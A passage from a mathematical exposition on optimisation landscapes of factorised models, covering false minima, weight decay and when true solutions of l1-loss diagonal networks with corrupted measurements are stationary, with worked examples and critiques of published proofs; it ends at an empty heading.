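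Trager and colleagues call an architecture "filling" if its products include every matrix of the right size, and "non-filling" otherwise. They proved that, for any smooth convex $f$, every false minimum has a product of the highest rank the architecture allows, and that false minima exist exactly when $f$ has false minima on the set of matrices of that rank or less. In a filling architecture, that set contains every matrix of the right size, so the convex $f$ has no false minima on it, which recovers Laurent and von Brecht's theorem. In a non-filling architecture, the shape of the set can create false minima, and the factorisation adds no others.

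Squared error is an exception, since by Kawaguchi's theorem it has no false minima at any width. With inputs $X$ and targets $Y$, the loss $\|WX - Y\|_F^2$ equals $\|WP - Q\|_F^2$ plus a constant, where $P$ is the square root of $XX^\top$ and $Q$ depends only on the data. If $P$ is invertible, multiplying by it maps the set of matrices of rank at most $r$ onto itself, so minimizing the loss means finding the matrix in this set closest to $Q$ in Frobenius norm. Trager and colleagues show that, when the singular values of $Q$ (the strengths of its independent directions) are distinct and positive, the stationary points on this set are the matrices that keep $r$ of these directions, and only the one that keeps the $r$ strongest is a local minimum.

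The exception depends on the ordinary distance. Take the target $Y$ with diagonal $(3, 1)$ again, but with a hidden layer of width one, and count the squared errors of the off-diagonal entries four times:

$$f(X) = (x_{11} - 3)^2 + (x_{22} - 1)^2 + 4\,(x_{12}^2 + x_{21}^2).$$

This is still a smooth convex function. The best matrix of rank one is diagonal $(3, 0)$, with loss 1. Near the diagonal matrix $(0, 1)$, write $s$ and $t$ for the off-diagonal entries. Rank one forces $x_{11} = st / x_{22}$, so the loss is at least

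$$9 - \frac{6st}{x_{22}} + 4(s^2 + t^2) \;\ge\; 9 + \Bigl(4 - \frac{3}{x_{22}}\Bigr)(s^2 + t^2),$$

which is at least 9 as long as $x_{22}$ stays above $\tfrac34$. The weights $W_2 = (0, 1)^\top$ and $W_1 = (0, 1)$ are therefore a false minimum with loss 9. With ordinary squared error, where the factor 4 is 1, the same point is a saddle, as the table above has it.

Trager and colleagues found that this sensitivity is typical. For $3 \times 3$ matrices of rank one, the ordinary distance to a typical target has three stationary points. After almost any linear change of coordinates, which turns the distance into a different quadratic loss, the equations for a stationary point have 39 solutions over the complex numbers. The target determines how many of these are real and how many are local minima. In experiments with random choices, some of these losses had several local minima. If the measurements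 mix the entries arbitrarily, the loss in low-rank matrix recovery is a quadratic of this general kind, so using squared error does not by itself rule out false minima.

### False minima from weight decay

Training often adds weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The loss then depends on more than the product, since $(2, 2)$ and $(8, 0.5)$ have the same product but different penalties. The openness argument therefore does not apply, and false minima can appear even in the scalar model.

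With two layers and a penalty of strength $\lambda > 0$, the loss is $\tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, and the origin is never a non-global local minimum. The Hessian there has eigenvalues $\lambda + 1$ and $\lambda - 1$, so the origin is still a strict saddle for $\lambda < 1$. For $\lambda \ge 1$ it is the global minimum, because the penalty is at least $\lambda |w_1 w_2|$, which outweighs any gain from a better fit.

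With three layers the loss is

$$\tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 w_3 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2).$$

A small step away from the origin improves the fit only at third order, while the penalty grows at second order. The Hessian there is $\lambda$ times the identity, so the origin is a local minimum for every positive $\lambda$, however small. When $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.5 at the origin and about 0.145 at its lowest point, where all three weights are about 0.964. Between them is a strict saddle with loss about 0.5005, where all three weights are about 0.1. The basin around the origin is only about 0.0005 deep, but an algorithm that starts with small enough weights ends up at zero.

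When the penalty strength $\lambda$ is below about 0.397, the origin is the false minimum. Above that value, the origin is the global minimum, and the other minimum is false until it merges with the saddle at $\lambda \approx 0.472$ and disappears.

Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, analyzed the matrix version, excluding the purely scalar case. A product of $N$ matrices approximates a matrix $Y$ in squared error, and each layer has its own penalty. They show that at every stationary point the layers share the same singular values, up to scaling by the penalties. Each direction of $Y$ is either absent from the product or present at a strength that solves a fixed polynomial equation. With three or more layers and a small penalty, the equation has two positive solutions for each non-zero singular value of $Y$.

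A stationary point is a strict saddle if it uses the smaller solution in any direction, or if it keeps a weaker direction of $Y$ while leaving out a stronger one. If its product keeps the $k$ strongest directions, each at the larger solution, it is a local minimum for any $k$, including zero. It is a global minimum only if each direction, including those left out, has the strength that minimises its own share of the loss. For $Y$ with diagonal $(3, 1)$, three $2 \times 2$ layers and a penalty of 0.1 on each, there are local minima that keep no direction, only the stronger one, or both, and only those that keep both are global. Without the penalty, the stationary points that keep no direction or only the stronger one are saddles, some of them non-strict.

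Weight decay also removes the non-strict saddles in almost every case. Chen and colleagues prove that with three or more layers, a non-strict saddle exists only if the product of the penalty strengths equals a threshold set by one of the singular values of $Y$. At this threshold, the two positive solutions merge. For all other penalties, every stationary point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. With two layers, earlier work they cite shows that every stationary point is a global minimum or a strict saddle.

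## True solutions that are not stationary points

Under the $\ell_1$ loss, a diagonal network without weight decay has no false minima. A benign landscape also requires the global minima to be exactly the true solutions, which can fail when some measurements are wrong. Ma and Fattahi proved that some true solutions are then not even stationary points, so the loss falls to first order as the weights move away from them in some direction.

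A problem with three coefficients and three measurements shows how this happens. Let $\theta^\star = (1, 0, 0)$ and

$$x_1 = (2, 1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (2, 0, 1), \qquad x_3 = (1, 1, 1).$$

The correct readings are 2, 2 and 1, but the third carries an error of 5, so $y = (2, 2, 6)$. As a function of the coefficients, the loss is

$$f(\theta) = \tfrac13 \bigl( |2\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2| + |2\theta_1 + \theta_3 - 2| + |\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 - 6| \bigr).$$

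At $\theta^\star$ the first two terms are zero and the third gives a loss of $5/3$. Adding $s\,(-1, 2, 2)$ to the coefficients leaves the first two predictions at 2, because the fall in $\theta_1$ cancels the rise in the other coefficient. The third prediction rises by $3s$ towards the wrong reading, so the loss is $5/3 - s$ until it reaches zero at $s = 5/3$, where the coefficients are $(-\tfrac23, \tfrac{10}{3}, \tfrac{10}{3})$.

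Subgradients confirm that $\theta^\star$ is not stationary. The first two absolute values are at their kinks, so each contributes any slope between $-1$ and 1. Call these slopes $a$ and $b$. The third prediction is too low and contributes the slope $-1$. The subgradients of $f$ at $\theta^\star$ are therefore

$$g = \tfrac13\,(a x_1 + b x_2 - x_3) = \tfrac13\,(2a + 2b - 1,\; a - 1,\; b - 1).$$

The last two entries are zero only if $a = b = 1$, and then the first entry is 1, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ gives the zero vector.

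This is a one-layer model with a convex loss, so depth does not cause the problem. With one layer, the only true solution is $\theta^\star$. Because the loss is convex, the subgradient method can find a global minimum, but here the global minimum is the wrong vector. The usual remedy is to add a penalty that favours sparse coefficients. If we add $\lambda(|\theta_1| + |\theta_2| + |\theta_3|)$ to $f$, then $\theta^\star$ is a minimum for every $\lambda$ between $1/3$ and $5/3$. Ma and Fattahi ask what happens without any penalty.

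### The theorem

Theorem 1 in Ma and Fattahi's NeurIPS paper generalises the example to random data. The inputs are Gaussian and the noise is as described earlier: $pm$ of the $m$ measurements are corrupted, and each of their errors has size at least $t_0$ with probability at least $p_0$. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of all true solutions of an $N$-layer diagonal network, for any $N \ge 1$, and let $0 < p < 1/2$. If $m \le 0.1d$, then with probability at least $1/16$

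$$\inf_{w^\star \in \mathcal{W}} \;\; \inf_{\|w - w^\star\|_\infty \le \gamma} \bigl\{ L(w) - L(w^\star) \bigr\} \;\le\; -c\, p_0\, p\, \gamma$$

for every $\gamma$ up to a constant times $t_0$, where $c$ is a positive constant. The condition $\|w - w^\star\|_\infty \le \gamma$ means that no single weight moves by more than $\gamma$. The proof uses the same true solution for every $\gamma$, so near that solution the loss falls in proportion to the distance, and the solution is not stationary.

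The theorem also has a second half. If $m$ is larger than a constant times $d/(1-2p)^2$, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(d)}$ no weights have a lower loss than the true solutions, so every true solution is a global minimum. (The notation $\Omega(d)$ stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to $d$.)

Ma and Fattahi's July 2022 preprint has a different proof of the first half, with a larger bound on the fall and a narrower range of $\gamma$. The fall is proportional to $\gamma$ in both versions.

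### The proof for one layer

The proof does for many measurements what the direction $(-1, 2, 2)$ does for three. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. Ma and Fattahi look for a change $\Delta$ in the coefficients that solves $X\Delta = b$, where

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if measurement } i \text{ is clean,} \\ \operatorname{sign}(\varepsilon_i)\,\min(\xi, |\varepsilon_i|) & \text{if it is corrupted.} \end{cases}$$

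The number $\xi$ limits how far each prediction moves. The system has $m$ equations and $d$ unknowns. When $m \le d$, its Gaussian rows are linearly independent with probability 1, so a solution exists.

Adding $\Delta$ to $\theta^\star$ leaves every clean prediction exact. Each corrupted prediction moves towards its wrong reading without passing it, so its error shrinks by $\min(\xi, |\varepsilon_i|)$. Write $S$ for the set of corrupted measurements. Then

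$$L(\theta^\star + \Delta) - L(\theta^\star) = -\frac1m \sum_{i \in S} \min(\xi, |\varepsilon_i|).$$

In the example, $b = (0, 0, \xi)$ for $\xi \le 5$, and the solution is $\Delta = \tfrac{\xi}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$.

Counting the errors of size at least $t_0$ gives a lower bound on the sum. Their number is binomial with mean at least $p_0 p m$, so if $p_0 p m > 1$, there are at least $p_0 p m$ of them with probability at least $1/4$. In that case, the loss falls by at least $p_0\, p \min(\xi, t_0)$.

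It remains to show that $\Delta$ is small, but the published argument for this has a gap. Ma and Fattahi change only the first $m$ coefficients, which requires inverting an $m \times m$ Gaussian matrix, and they treat that matrix as well conditioned. A square Gaussian matrix is usually not well conditioned, because its smallest singular value is of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ rather than $\sqrt{m}$.

Using all $d$ coefficients closes the gap. The shortest solution of $X\Delta = b$ has length at most $\|b\|_2$ divided by the smallest singular value of $X$. For an $m \times d$ Gaussian matrix with large $d$, this singular value is close to $\sqrt d - \sqrt m$, which is at least $0.68\sqrt d$ if $m \le 0.1d$. The length of $b$ is at most $\xi\sqrt{m}$, which is then at most $0.32\,\xi\sqrt d$. So $\Delta$ has length at most about $0.46\,\xi$, no coefficient changes by more than $\xi$, and we can set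 $\xi = \gamma$. This step needs $m$ to be well below $d$.

Both random conditions hold with probability at least $1/16$, but this bound is not an estimate of how often the loss decreases as one moves away from the true solution.

### The proof for more layers

For $N$ layers, Ma and Fattahi choose the true solution in which $w_1 = \theta^\star$ and every other layer consists of ones. Adding $\Delta$ to $w_1$ changes the product from $\theta^\star$ to $\theta^\star + \Delta$, so the loss falls by the same amount as it does with one layer.

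In the example with two layers, the true solution is $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $w_2 = (1, 1, 1)$, and the loss is $5/3 - s$ when $w_1$ moves by $s\,(-1, 2, 2)$. The subgradient for each layer is a subgradient $g$ of $f$ multiplied entrywise by the other layer:

$$\text{for } w_1:\; (g_1, g_2, g_3), \qquad \text{for } w_2:\; (g_1, 0, 0).$$

Both are zero only if $g = 0$, which is impossible. The subgradients do not even come close to zero. Whatever $a$ and $b$ are, the inner product of $g$ with $(-1, 2, 2)$ is

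$$\tfrac13\bigl( -(2a + 2b - 1) + 2(a - 1) + 2(b - 1) \bigr) = -1,$$

and $(-1, 2, 2)$ has length 3, so every subgradient has length at least $1/3$.

The balanced solution $w_1 = w_2 = (1, 0, 0)$, by contrast, is stationary. The subgradient for each layer is $(g_1, 0, 0)$, and choosing $a = b = \tfrac14$ gives $g = (0, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, which makes both layers' subgradients zero. Changing the coefficients directly could still lower the loss, but the zeros in each layer cancel the nonzero entries of $g$ in the other layer's subgradient.

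True solutions also differ in how steeply the loss falls around them. The layers $(0.01, 0, 0)$ and $(100, 100, 100)$ have the product $\theta^\star$ too. Moving the first layer by $(-\tfrac{1}{60}, \tfrac{1}{30}, \tfrac{1}{30})$ reduces the loss from $5/3$ to zero, although no weight moves by more than 0.034. With two or more layers, $\mathcal{W}$ contains true solutions with arbitrarily unbalanced layers, so for fixed data the infimum in Theorem 1 equals minus the loss at a true solution, however small $\gamma$ is. The bound is therefore informative only for a particular true solution, such as the one in the proof.

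### Enough measurements to make every true solution a minimum

The second half of the theorem rests on the clean measurements outvoting the corrupted ones. Suppose that a change of the weights moves the product from $\theta^\star$ to $\theta^\star + \Delta$. A clean measurement then gains an error of $|\langle x_i, \Delta \rangle|$. A corrupted one can lose at most the same amount, because $|z - \varepsilon_i| - |\varepsilon_i| \ge -|z|$ for any number $z$. Hence

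$$L(w) - L(w^\star) \;\ge\; \frac1m \sum_{i \notin S} |\langle x_i, \Delta \rangle| - \frac1m \sum_{i \in S} |\langle x_i, \Delta \rangle| .$$

If $\Delta$ has length 1, each $|\langle x_i, \Delta\rangle|$ is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, with mean $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The right-hand side then averages about $0.80\,(1 - 2p)$, which is positive when fewer than half of the measurements are corrupted.

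The right-hand side must be positive in every direction, not only on average, because an algorithm can follow any direction in which the corrupted measurements dominate. Ma and Fattahi use a standard bound that simultaneously keeps the averages for all directions within order $\sqrt{d/m}$ of their means. The right-hand side is therefore positive in every direction when $m$ exceeds a constant times $d/(1 - 2p)^2$. For $d = 500$ and $p = 10\%$, $d/(1-2p)^2$ is about 781.

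This argument concerns only the product, so it does not depend on the size of the errors or the number of layers. The condition $p < 1/2$ matters only here, because the proof of the first half also works for larger $p$.

### Which true solutions are stationary

Theorem 1 guarantees that there is a non-stationary true solution when data are scarce, and the example also has a stationary one. The two differ in their free coordinates, which are those where at most one layer has a zero entry. **A true solution is stationary exactly when $\theta^\star$ minimises the $\ell_1$ loss among all vectors that differ from $\theta^\star$ only at the solution's free coordinates.**

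The derivation uses two facts that Li, So and Ma (2020) explain in *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization*. The first is that the chain rule holds exactly for a convex function of a smooth map. Every subgradient of $L$ at $w$ therefore comes from a single subgradient $g$ of $f$ at the product, multiplied by the other layers as the gradient is for a smooth loss. These multipliers are all zero at a coordinate exactly when it is not free, so the weights are stationary exactly when some subgradient $g$ of $f$ at the product is zero at all the free coordinates.

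The second fact is the optimality condition for a convex function on a subspace. A point in the subspace minimises the function there exactly when some subgradient at that point is orthogonal to the subspace. If only the free coordinates vary in the subspace, this means that the subgradient is zero at the free coordinates, which is the same condition.

The chain rule must be exact here because rules of this kind can fail for other functions with kinks. Li and colleagues give the example $\max\{x, 0\} + \min\{x, 0\}$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. Adding the possible slopes of the two parts at $x = 0$ gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains 0 and would wrongly make that point stationary. The $\ell_1$ loss of a diagonal network avoids this problem because it is subdifferentially regular. For such functions, a point is stationary exactly when no direction decreases the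 function at first order.

Here is the rule applied to several true solutions of the example.

| Layers | Free coordinates | Slopes $a$, $b$ that give a zero subgradient | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ | 1 | $a = b = \tfrac14$ | yes |
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ | 1 and 2 | $a = 1$, $b = -\tfrac12$ | yes |
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ | all | none | no |
| $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ | all | none | no |
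| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$, $(1,1,1)$ | all | none | no |
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ | 1 | $a = b = \tfrac14$ | yes |

In the fourth row both layers contain a zero, but never at the same coordinate. In the last row one layer has no zeros, but the other two are both zero at coordinates 2 and 3, which is enough to make the point stationary. The rule also covers a single layer, where every coordinate is free.

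Coordinates where $\theta^\star_j \neq 0$ are always free. With two layers, the weights for a coordinate where $\theta^\star_j = 0$ satisfy $uv = 0$, which gives two lines that cross at $u = v = 0$. The coordinate is free everywhere on these lines except at the crossing. A true solution drawn from a continuous distribution along the lines therefore has only free coordinates, with probability 1. In the balanced solution, all coordinates with $\theta^\star_j = 0$ are at the crossing, so none of them are free.

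#### How many measurements a true solution needs

Suppose first that the number $m$ of readings is at most the number $q$ of free coordinates, and that at least one error is not zero. Gaussian inputs restricted to the free coordinates are still linearly independent, so changing only these coordinates can fit every reading, including the wrong ones. The loss at $\theta^\star$ is positive, so $\theta^\star$ does not minimize the loss over its free coordinates, and by the rule the true solution is not stationary. In the example $m = 3$, and the table rows where the true solution is not stationary are those with three free coordinates.

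If $m$ exceeds a constant times $q/(1-2p)^2$, the voting argument applies with $q$ in place of $d$, because $\Delta$ is non-zero only at the free coordinates. For any set of free coordinates chosen without looking at the data, $\theta^\star$ is then the minimum over that set with high probability, and the true solution is stationary. Ma and Fattahi use this step for the balanced solution, where the free coordinates are those at which $\theta^\star$ is non-zero.

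The number of measurements needed for stationarity thus ranges from order $k$ for the balanced solution to order $d$ for a two-layer solution in which one layer has no zeros. Ma and Fattahi's motivating example has $d = 500$, $m = 300$ and $p = 10\%$. With these values, any true solution with 300 or more free coordinates is not stationary. If we also assume $k = 5$, then $k/(1-2p)^2$ is only about 8, so 300 measurements are enough for the balanced solution even if the constant multiplying this term is as large as 30.

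### No true solution is a local minimum

The balanced solution is stationary, but it is not necessarily a minimum. When $m \le d$, no true solution is a minimum, which is stronger than the existence claim in Theorem 1.

Because the entrywise product is an open map, a true solution can be a local minimum only if its loss is the lowest possible. If the $x_i$ are linearly independent, which requires $m \le d$, some coefficient vector fits all the readings exactly, so the lowest value of $f$ is zero. The loss at $\theta^\star$ is the average of $|\varepsilon_i|$, so if any error is nonzero, this loss is positive and no true solution is a local minimum of $L$.

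This holds for every depth and every true solution, and a single corrupted measurement is enough. It also covers cases outside Theorem 1. Ma and Fattahi's motivating example has 300 measurements, more than $0.1d = 50$, so the first half of the theorem does not apply to it. But since $300 \le d = 500$, Gaussian inputs are linearly independent with probability 1, and a true solution can be a stationary point only if all the errors happen to be zero. With 30 corrupted measurements and $p_0 = 0.1$, the probability of this is at most $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If the errors have a continuous distribution, it is zero.

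In return, Theorem 1 gives a rate. The openness argument shows that lower losses exist arbitrarily close to a true solution, but not how much lower they are. In the example, the balanced layers $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$ can move to

$$w_1 = (1 - s, \sqrt{2s}, \sqrt{2s}), \qquad w_2 = (1, \sqrt{2s}, \sqrt{2s}),$$

whose product is $\theta^\star + s\,(-1, 2, 2)$. The loss is again $5/3 - s$, but the weights have to move by a distance proportional to $\sqrt s$ to achieve this. The balanced solution is a strict saddle here.

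### Why the subgradient method cannot settle at a non-stationary point

The loss around a non-stationary true solution pushes the weights away, and the push does not weaken as the weights get closer. Take the true solution $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ again and consider all weights within 0.1 of it in every entry. Throughout this box the third prediction stays below 6, and every subgradient for $w_1$ has an inner product of at most $-0.56$ with $(-1, 2, 2)$. Each step of size $\eta$ therefore raises the quantity

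$$-w_{1,1} + 2w_{1,2} + 2w_{1,3}$$

by at least $0.56\,\eta$. Inside the box, this quantity can be at most 0.5 above its value at the true solution. With steps of 0.01, the method leaves the box in fewer than 90 steps, even if it starts exactly at the true solution.

The same argument works in general. At a non-stationary point $\bar w$, the subgradients form a closed, bounded and convex set that does not contain zero. There is therefore a unit vector $u$ and a number $c > 0$ such that every subgradient at $\bar w$ has an inner product of at least $c$ with $u$. Subgradients at nearby points are close to subgradients at $\bar w$, so in some neighbourhood the inner product is still at least $c/2$. While the weights stay in that neighbourhood, each step of size $\eta_t$ moves them by at least $c\,\eta_t/2$ in the direction $-u$. If the step sizes sum to infinity, the weights cannot stay there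 forever, so they cannot converge to $\bar w$.

*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) proves a stronger result, which does not assume that the weights converge. Suppose the weights stay bounded, and the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. Then every limit point of the weights is stationary. This holds for a very wide class of losses, including the $\ell_1$ loss of a diagonal network, even when the subgradients are noisy.

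Cai, Lai and Li (2026), in *Global convergence of the subgradient method for robust signal recovery*, proved that the weights converge to a single stationary point in three related factorised models with corrupted data, provided the steps are small enough and of order $1/k$ at iteration $k$. One of these models is robust matrix sensing (low-rank matrix recovery with some wrong measurements), for which the proof also needs a mild non-degeneracy condition.

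The condition that the step sizes add up to infinity is necessary, because without it the method can converge to a point that is not stationary. For example, minimising $|x|$ from $x = 10$ with steps of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$ and so on converges to $x = 8$, where the slope is 1, because the steps add up to only 2. Exponentially shrinking steps always have a finite sum, and Ma and Fattahi use such steps in some of their experiments. Convergence in those runs would not by itself show that the limit is stationary, but the runs also track the distance to the ground truth.

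Even when a true solution is a stationary point, the weights may not stay near it. Josz and Lai (2022), in *Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, call a point stable if the method stays arbitrarily close to it forever, provided it starts close enough and its constant step size is small enough. They proved that, for a class of losses that includes this one, every stable point is a local minimum. When $m \le d$ and some error is not zero, no true solution is a local minimum, so none is stable, not even the balanced one. The method can therefore start arbitrarily close to a true solution, with an arbitrarily small step size, and still eventually move away. It may stay nearby for a long time first, and Ma and Fattahi's guarantee for scarce data is of this kind, covering only a limited number of iterations.

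General theorems about escaping saddles do not determine how long a method stays near one. In non-smooth problems, they usually assume that the saddle lies on a smooth surface along which the loss is smooth and away from which it rises sharply. A saddle without such a surface is called inactive. *On the Absence of Identifiable Manifolds in Finite-Max Composite Optimization* (2026) studies the model in which both layers are the same vector $u$, so that the coefficients are $u \odot u$. Sharing the weights removes the unbalanced true solutions, because $u_j$ must be zero wherever $\theta^\star_j$ is. With the $\ell_1$ loss, every remaining true solution is an inactive stationary point, so theorems that rely on such a surface do not guarantee that the subgradient method leaves it.

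## How depth flattens the loss around the balanced solution

With scarce data the balanced solution is stationary but not a minimum, so what matters in practice is how fast the loss falls around it. Theorem 4 in Ma and Fattahi gives the rate. Let the corrupted measurements be a minority, and let $m$ be at most $0.1d$ and at least a constant times $k\log(d)/(1-2p)^2$. Take the balanced solution $w^\star$ of a network with $N \ge 2$ layers, and a distance $\gamma$ that is at most 1 and at most $t_0/\sqrt d$. Then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(k)}$,

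$$\inf_{\|w - w^\star\|_\infty \le \gamma} \bigl\{ L(w) - L(w^\star) \bigr\} \;\ge\; -C\,\frac{d}{\sqrt m}\,\gamma^N ,$$

and, with probability at least $1/16$, the same infimum is at most $-c\,\sqrt{p_0 p}\,\frac{d}{\sqrt m}\,\gamma^N$, where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. So if no weight moves by more than $\gamma$, the loss can fall by at most the order of $(d/\sqrt m)\,\gamma^N$, and with constant probability it does fall by that order. Each extra layer multiplies the fall by another factor of $\gamma$.

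Both the preprint and the NeurIPS version print the difference with the sign reversed, as $L(w^\star) - L(w)$. The proof uses the loss at the moved weights minus the loss at $w^\star$. As printed, the first inequality would limit how much the loss can rise, and that limit does not hold. In the three-measurement example, with $\theta^\star = (1,0,0)$, raising the first entry of one layer of the balanced solution from 1 to 1.1 raises the loss by 0.1 at any depth. The rise is proportional to $\gamma$, not to $\gamma^N$.

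### Where the power of N comes from

Off the support, where $\theta^\star$ is zero, every layer of the balanced solution is zero too. If the layers change by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$, the product at such a coordinate $j$ becomes $\delta_{1,j} \cdots \delta_{N,j}$, which is at most $\gamma^N in size. On the support, the product changes in proportion to $\gamma$.

Write the change in the product as $\Delta' + \Delta''$, with $\Delta'$ on the support and $\Delta''$ off it. $\Delta'$ alone cannot lower the loss, because $m$ is large enough for the clean measurements to outvote the corrupted ones in all directions within the $k$ support coordinates. The loss can therefore fall by at most the average of $|\langle x_i, \Delta'' \rangle|$. That average is at most $\|X\Delta''\|_2/\sqrt m$. The largest singular value of the Gaussian matrix $X$ is close to $\sqrt d + \sqrt m$, and $\Delta''$ has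 length at most $\sqrt d\,\gamma^N$, so the fall is at most about

$$\frac{(\sqrt d + \sqrt m)\,\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}\,\gamma^N \;\le\; 1.32\,\frac{d}{\sqrt m}\,\gamma^N .$$

The factor $d/\sqrt m$ arises because up to $d$ coordinates can each contribute a tiny change. With $d = 500$ and $m = 50$, it is about 71.

For the second half of the theorem, Ma and Fattahi fix the weights on the support and vary the others. The product off the support can then be any vector in the cube with entries between $-\gamma^N$ and $\gamma^N$. The published proof replaces this cube with a ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\gamma^N$. But the ball contains the cube, so the weights may not be able to produce a change in the ball that lowers the loss.

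A different argument gives the same rate. When $m \le 0.1d$ and $k$ is negligible next to $d$, Gordon's inequality for Gaussian matrices implies that the image of the cube under $X$ contains every vector of length up to about $0.48\,d\,\gamma^N$. Some small change of the weights therefore keeps all clean predictions exact and moves the predictions for $p_0 p m$ corrupted measurements, whose errors are at least $t_0$, towards their wrong readings by $0.48\,d\,\gamma^N/\sqrt{p_0 p m}$ each. If $\gamma$ is small enough that none of these predictions passes its reading, the average loss falls by $0.48\sqrt{p_0 p}\,(d/\sqrt m)\,\gamma^N$.

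In their motivating example, Ma and Fattahi also plotted the loss around the balanced solution along two directions, the steepest subgradient direction and the direction of most negative curvature after slightly smoothing the absolute values. The loss fell clearly along both with one layer, but hardly at all with two or three. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this example because it has too many measurements, but the upper bound on the fall doesn't need $m \le 0.1d$ if its constant may change.

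### The order of the fall at any true solution

The same reasoning applies to unbalanced solutions. If every weight may move by up to $\gamma$, a coordinate that is zero in $z \ge 1$ layers can change by order $\gamma^z$, and a coordinate that is zero in no layer can change by order $\gamma$. The loss can then fall by order $\gamma^t$, where $t \ge 1$ is the smallest number such that $\theta^\star$ no longer minimises the loss when all coordinates that are zero in at most $t$ layers may move.

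The loss can fall by at most the order of $\gamma^t$, because $\theta^\star$ is still optimal when only coordinates with fewer than $t$ zero layers move. The remaining coordinates change by at most the order of $\gamma^t$, and the $\ell_1$ loss changes at most in proportion. A fall of this order is also achievable, because some direction lowers the loss and involves only coordinates with up to $t$ zero layers. The loss is convex in the coefficients, so it falls at least in proportion to the step along this direction, and the weights can take a step of order $\gamma^t$.

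For $t = 1$, this is the free-coordinate rule, and the true solution is not stationary. For $t = 2$, the true solution is a strict saddle, and for larger $t$ it is a non-strict saddle. At the balanced solution, every coordinate is zero in either none of the layers or all $N$ of them, so $t = N$ in the setting of Theorem 4.

In the three-measurement example, the loss at $\theta^\star + s\,(-1,2,2)$ is $5/3 - s$. Suppose each weight can move by at most $\gamma = 0.1$. From the unbalanced solution with layers $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, moving the first layer by $0.05\,(-1,2,2)$ lowers the loss by 0.05, and moving the second layer as well increases the decrease to 0.055. From the balanced two-layer solution, the second and third coefficients can reach only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so $s$ is at most 0.005 and the loss falls by at most 0.005. With three layers, these coefficients can reach only 0.001,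 and the loss falls by at most 0.0005. No other direction gives a larger decrease from either balanced solution.

| Layers | Zero layers at coordinates 2 and 3 | Order of the fall | Largest fall at $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.055 |
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.005 |
| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.0055 |
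| $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0.0005 |

In the second row, coordinate 2 is free, but the loss falls only if coordinates 2 and 3 rise together, so the slower one limits how fast it falls. The fourth row has three layers, but its loss falls at second order, so depth alone does not flatten the loss. The extra layers must also be zero off the support.

### Flat downwards, steep upwards

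Theorem 4 bounds only how far the loss can fall. In the example, the largest rise within $\gamma = 0.1$ of the balanced solution grows with depth, from 0.30 with one layer to 0.33 with two and 0.45 with three, while the largest fall shrinks.

Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, points out that researchers do not agree on what "flat" means. Many use the Hessian, which does not exist at the kinks of an $\ell_1$ loss. Josz instead measures the largest change of the loss, up or down, within a small distance $r$ of a point. At the balanced solution of the example, this change is about $1.9r$, $2.4r$ and $2.9r$ for one, two and three layers, so depth makes the balanced solution sharper by this measure.

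At any fixed depth, however, the balanced solution is the flattest true solution to first order. For small $r$, the largest change is $r$ times the length of the longest subgradient. If $g$ is a subgradient in the coefficients, the squared length of the corresponding subgradient in the weights is

$$\sum_{j} g_j^2 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \prod_{l \ne n} w_{l,j}^2 \;\ge\; \sum_j g_j^2\, N\,(\theta^\star_j)^{2(N-1)/N},$$

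because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean. The balanced solution attains equality for every $g$.

### How the result depends on distance and scale

The choice of distance affects the comparison between depths. Ma and Fattahi limit the largest single change, so each layer can change by the same amount however deep the network is. If they limited the total length of the change instead, more layers would have to share the same total, which they consider an unfair advantage for deep models. In the example, a total length of 0.1 allows the loss to fall by about 0.00125 with two layers and 0.000034 with three, compared with 0.005 and 0.0005 under their limit. The exponent on the distance is $N$ in both cases.

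Rescaling the layers can also hide a steep descent, so measuring the loss at a single distance does not show whether a true solution is stationary. The layers $(100, 0, 0)$ and $(0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$ form a true solution that is not stationary, yet at $\gamma = 0.1$ the loss can fall by only 0.0055, about as little as at the balanced solution. At $\gamma = 0.001$, the fall is eleven times larger than at the balanced solution.

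A small fall in the loss does not show that a point is a good solution either. When all the weights are zero, the loss also falls only at order $\gamma^N$, although these weights predict zero for every input. The balanced solution is close to the truth because of the product of its weights. Its flatness only makes it easier to stay there, which Ma and Fattahi use to explain why the subgradient method remains near the truth for a long time.

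### Whether flat minima are better

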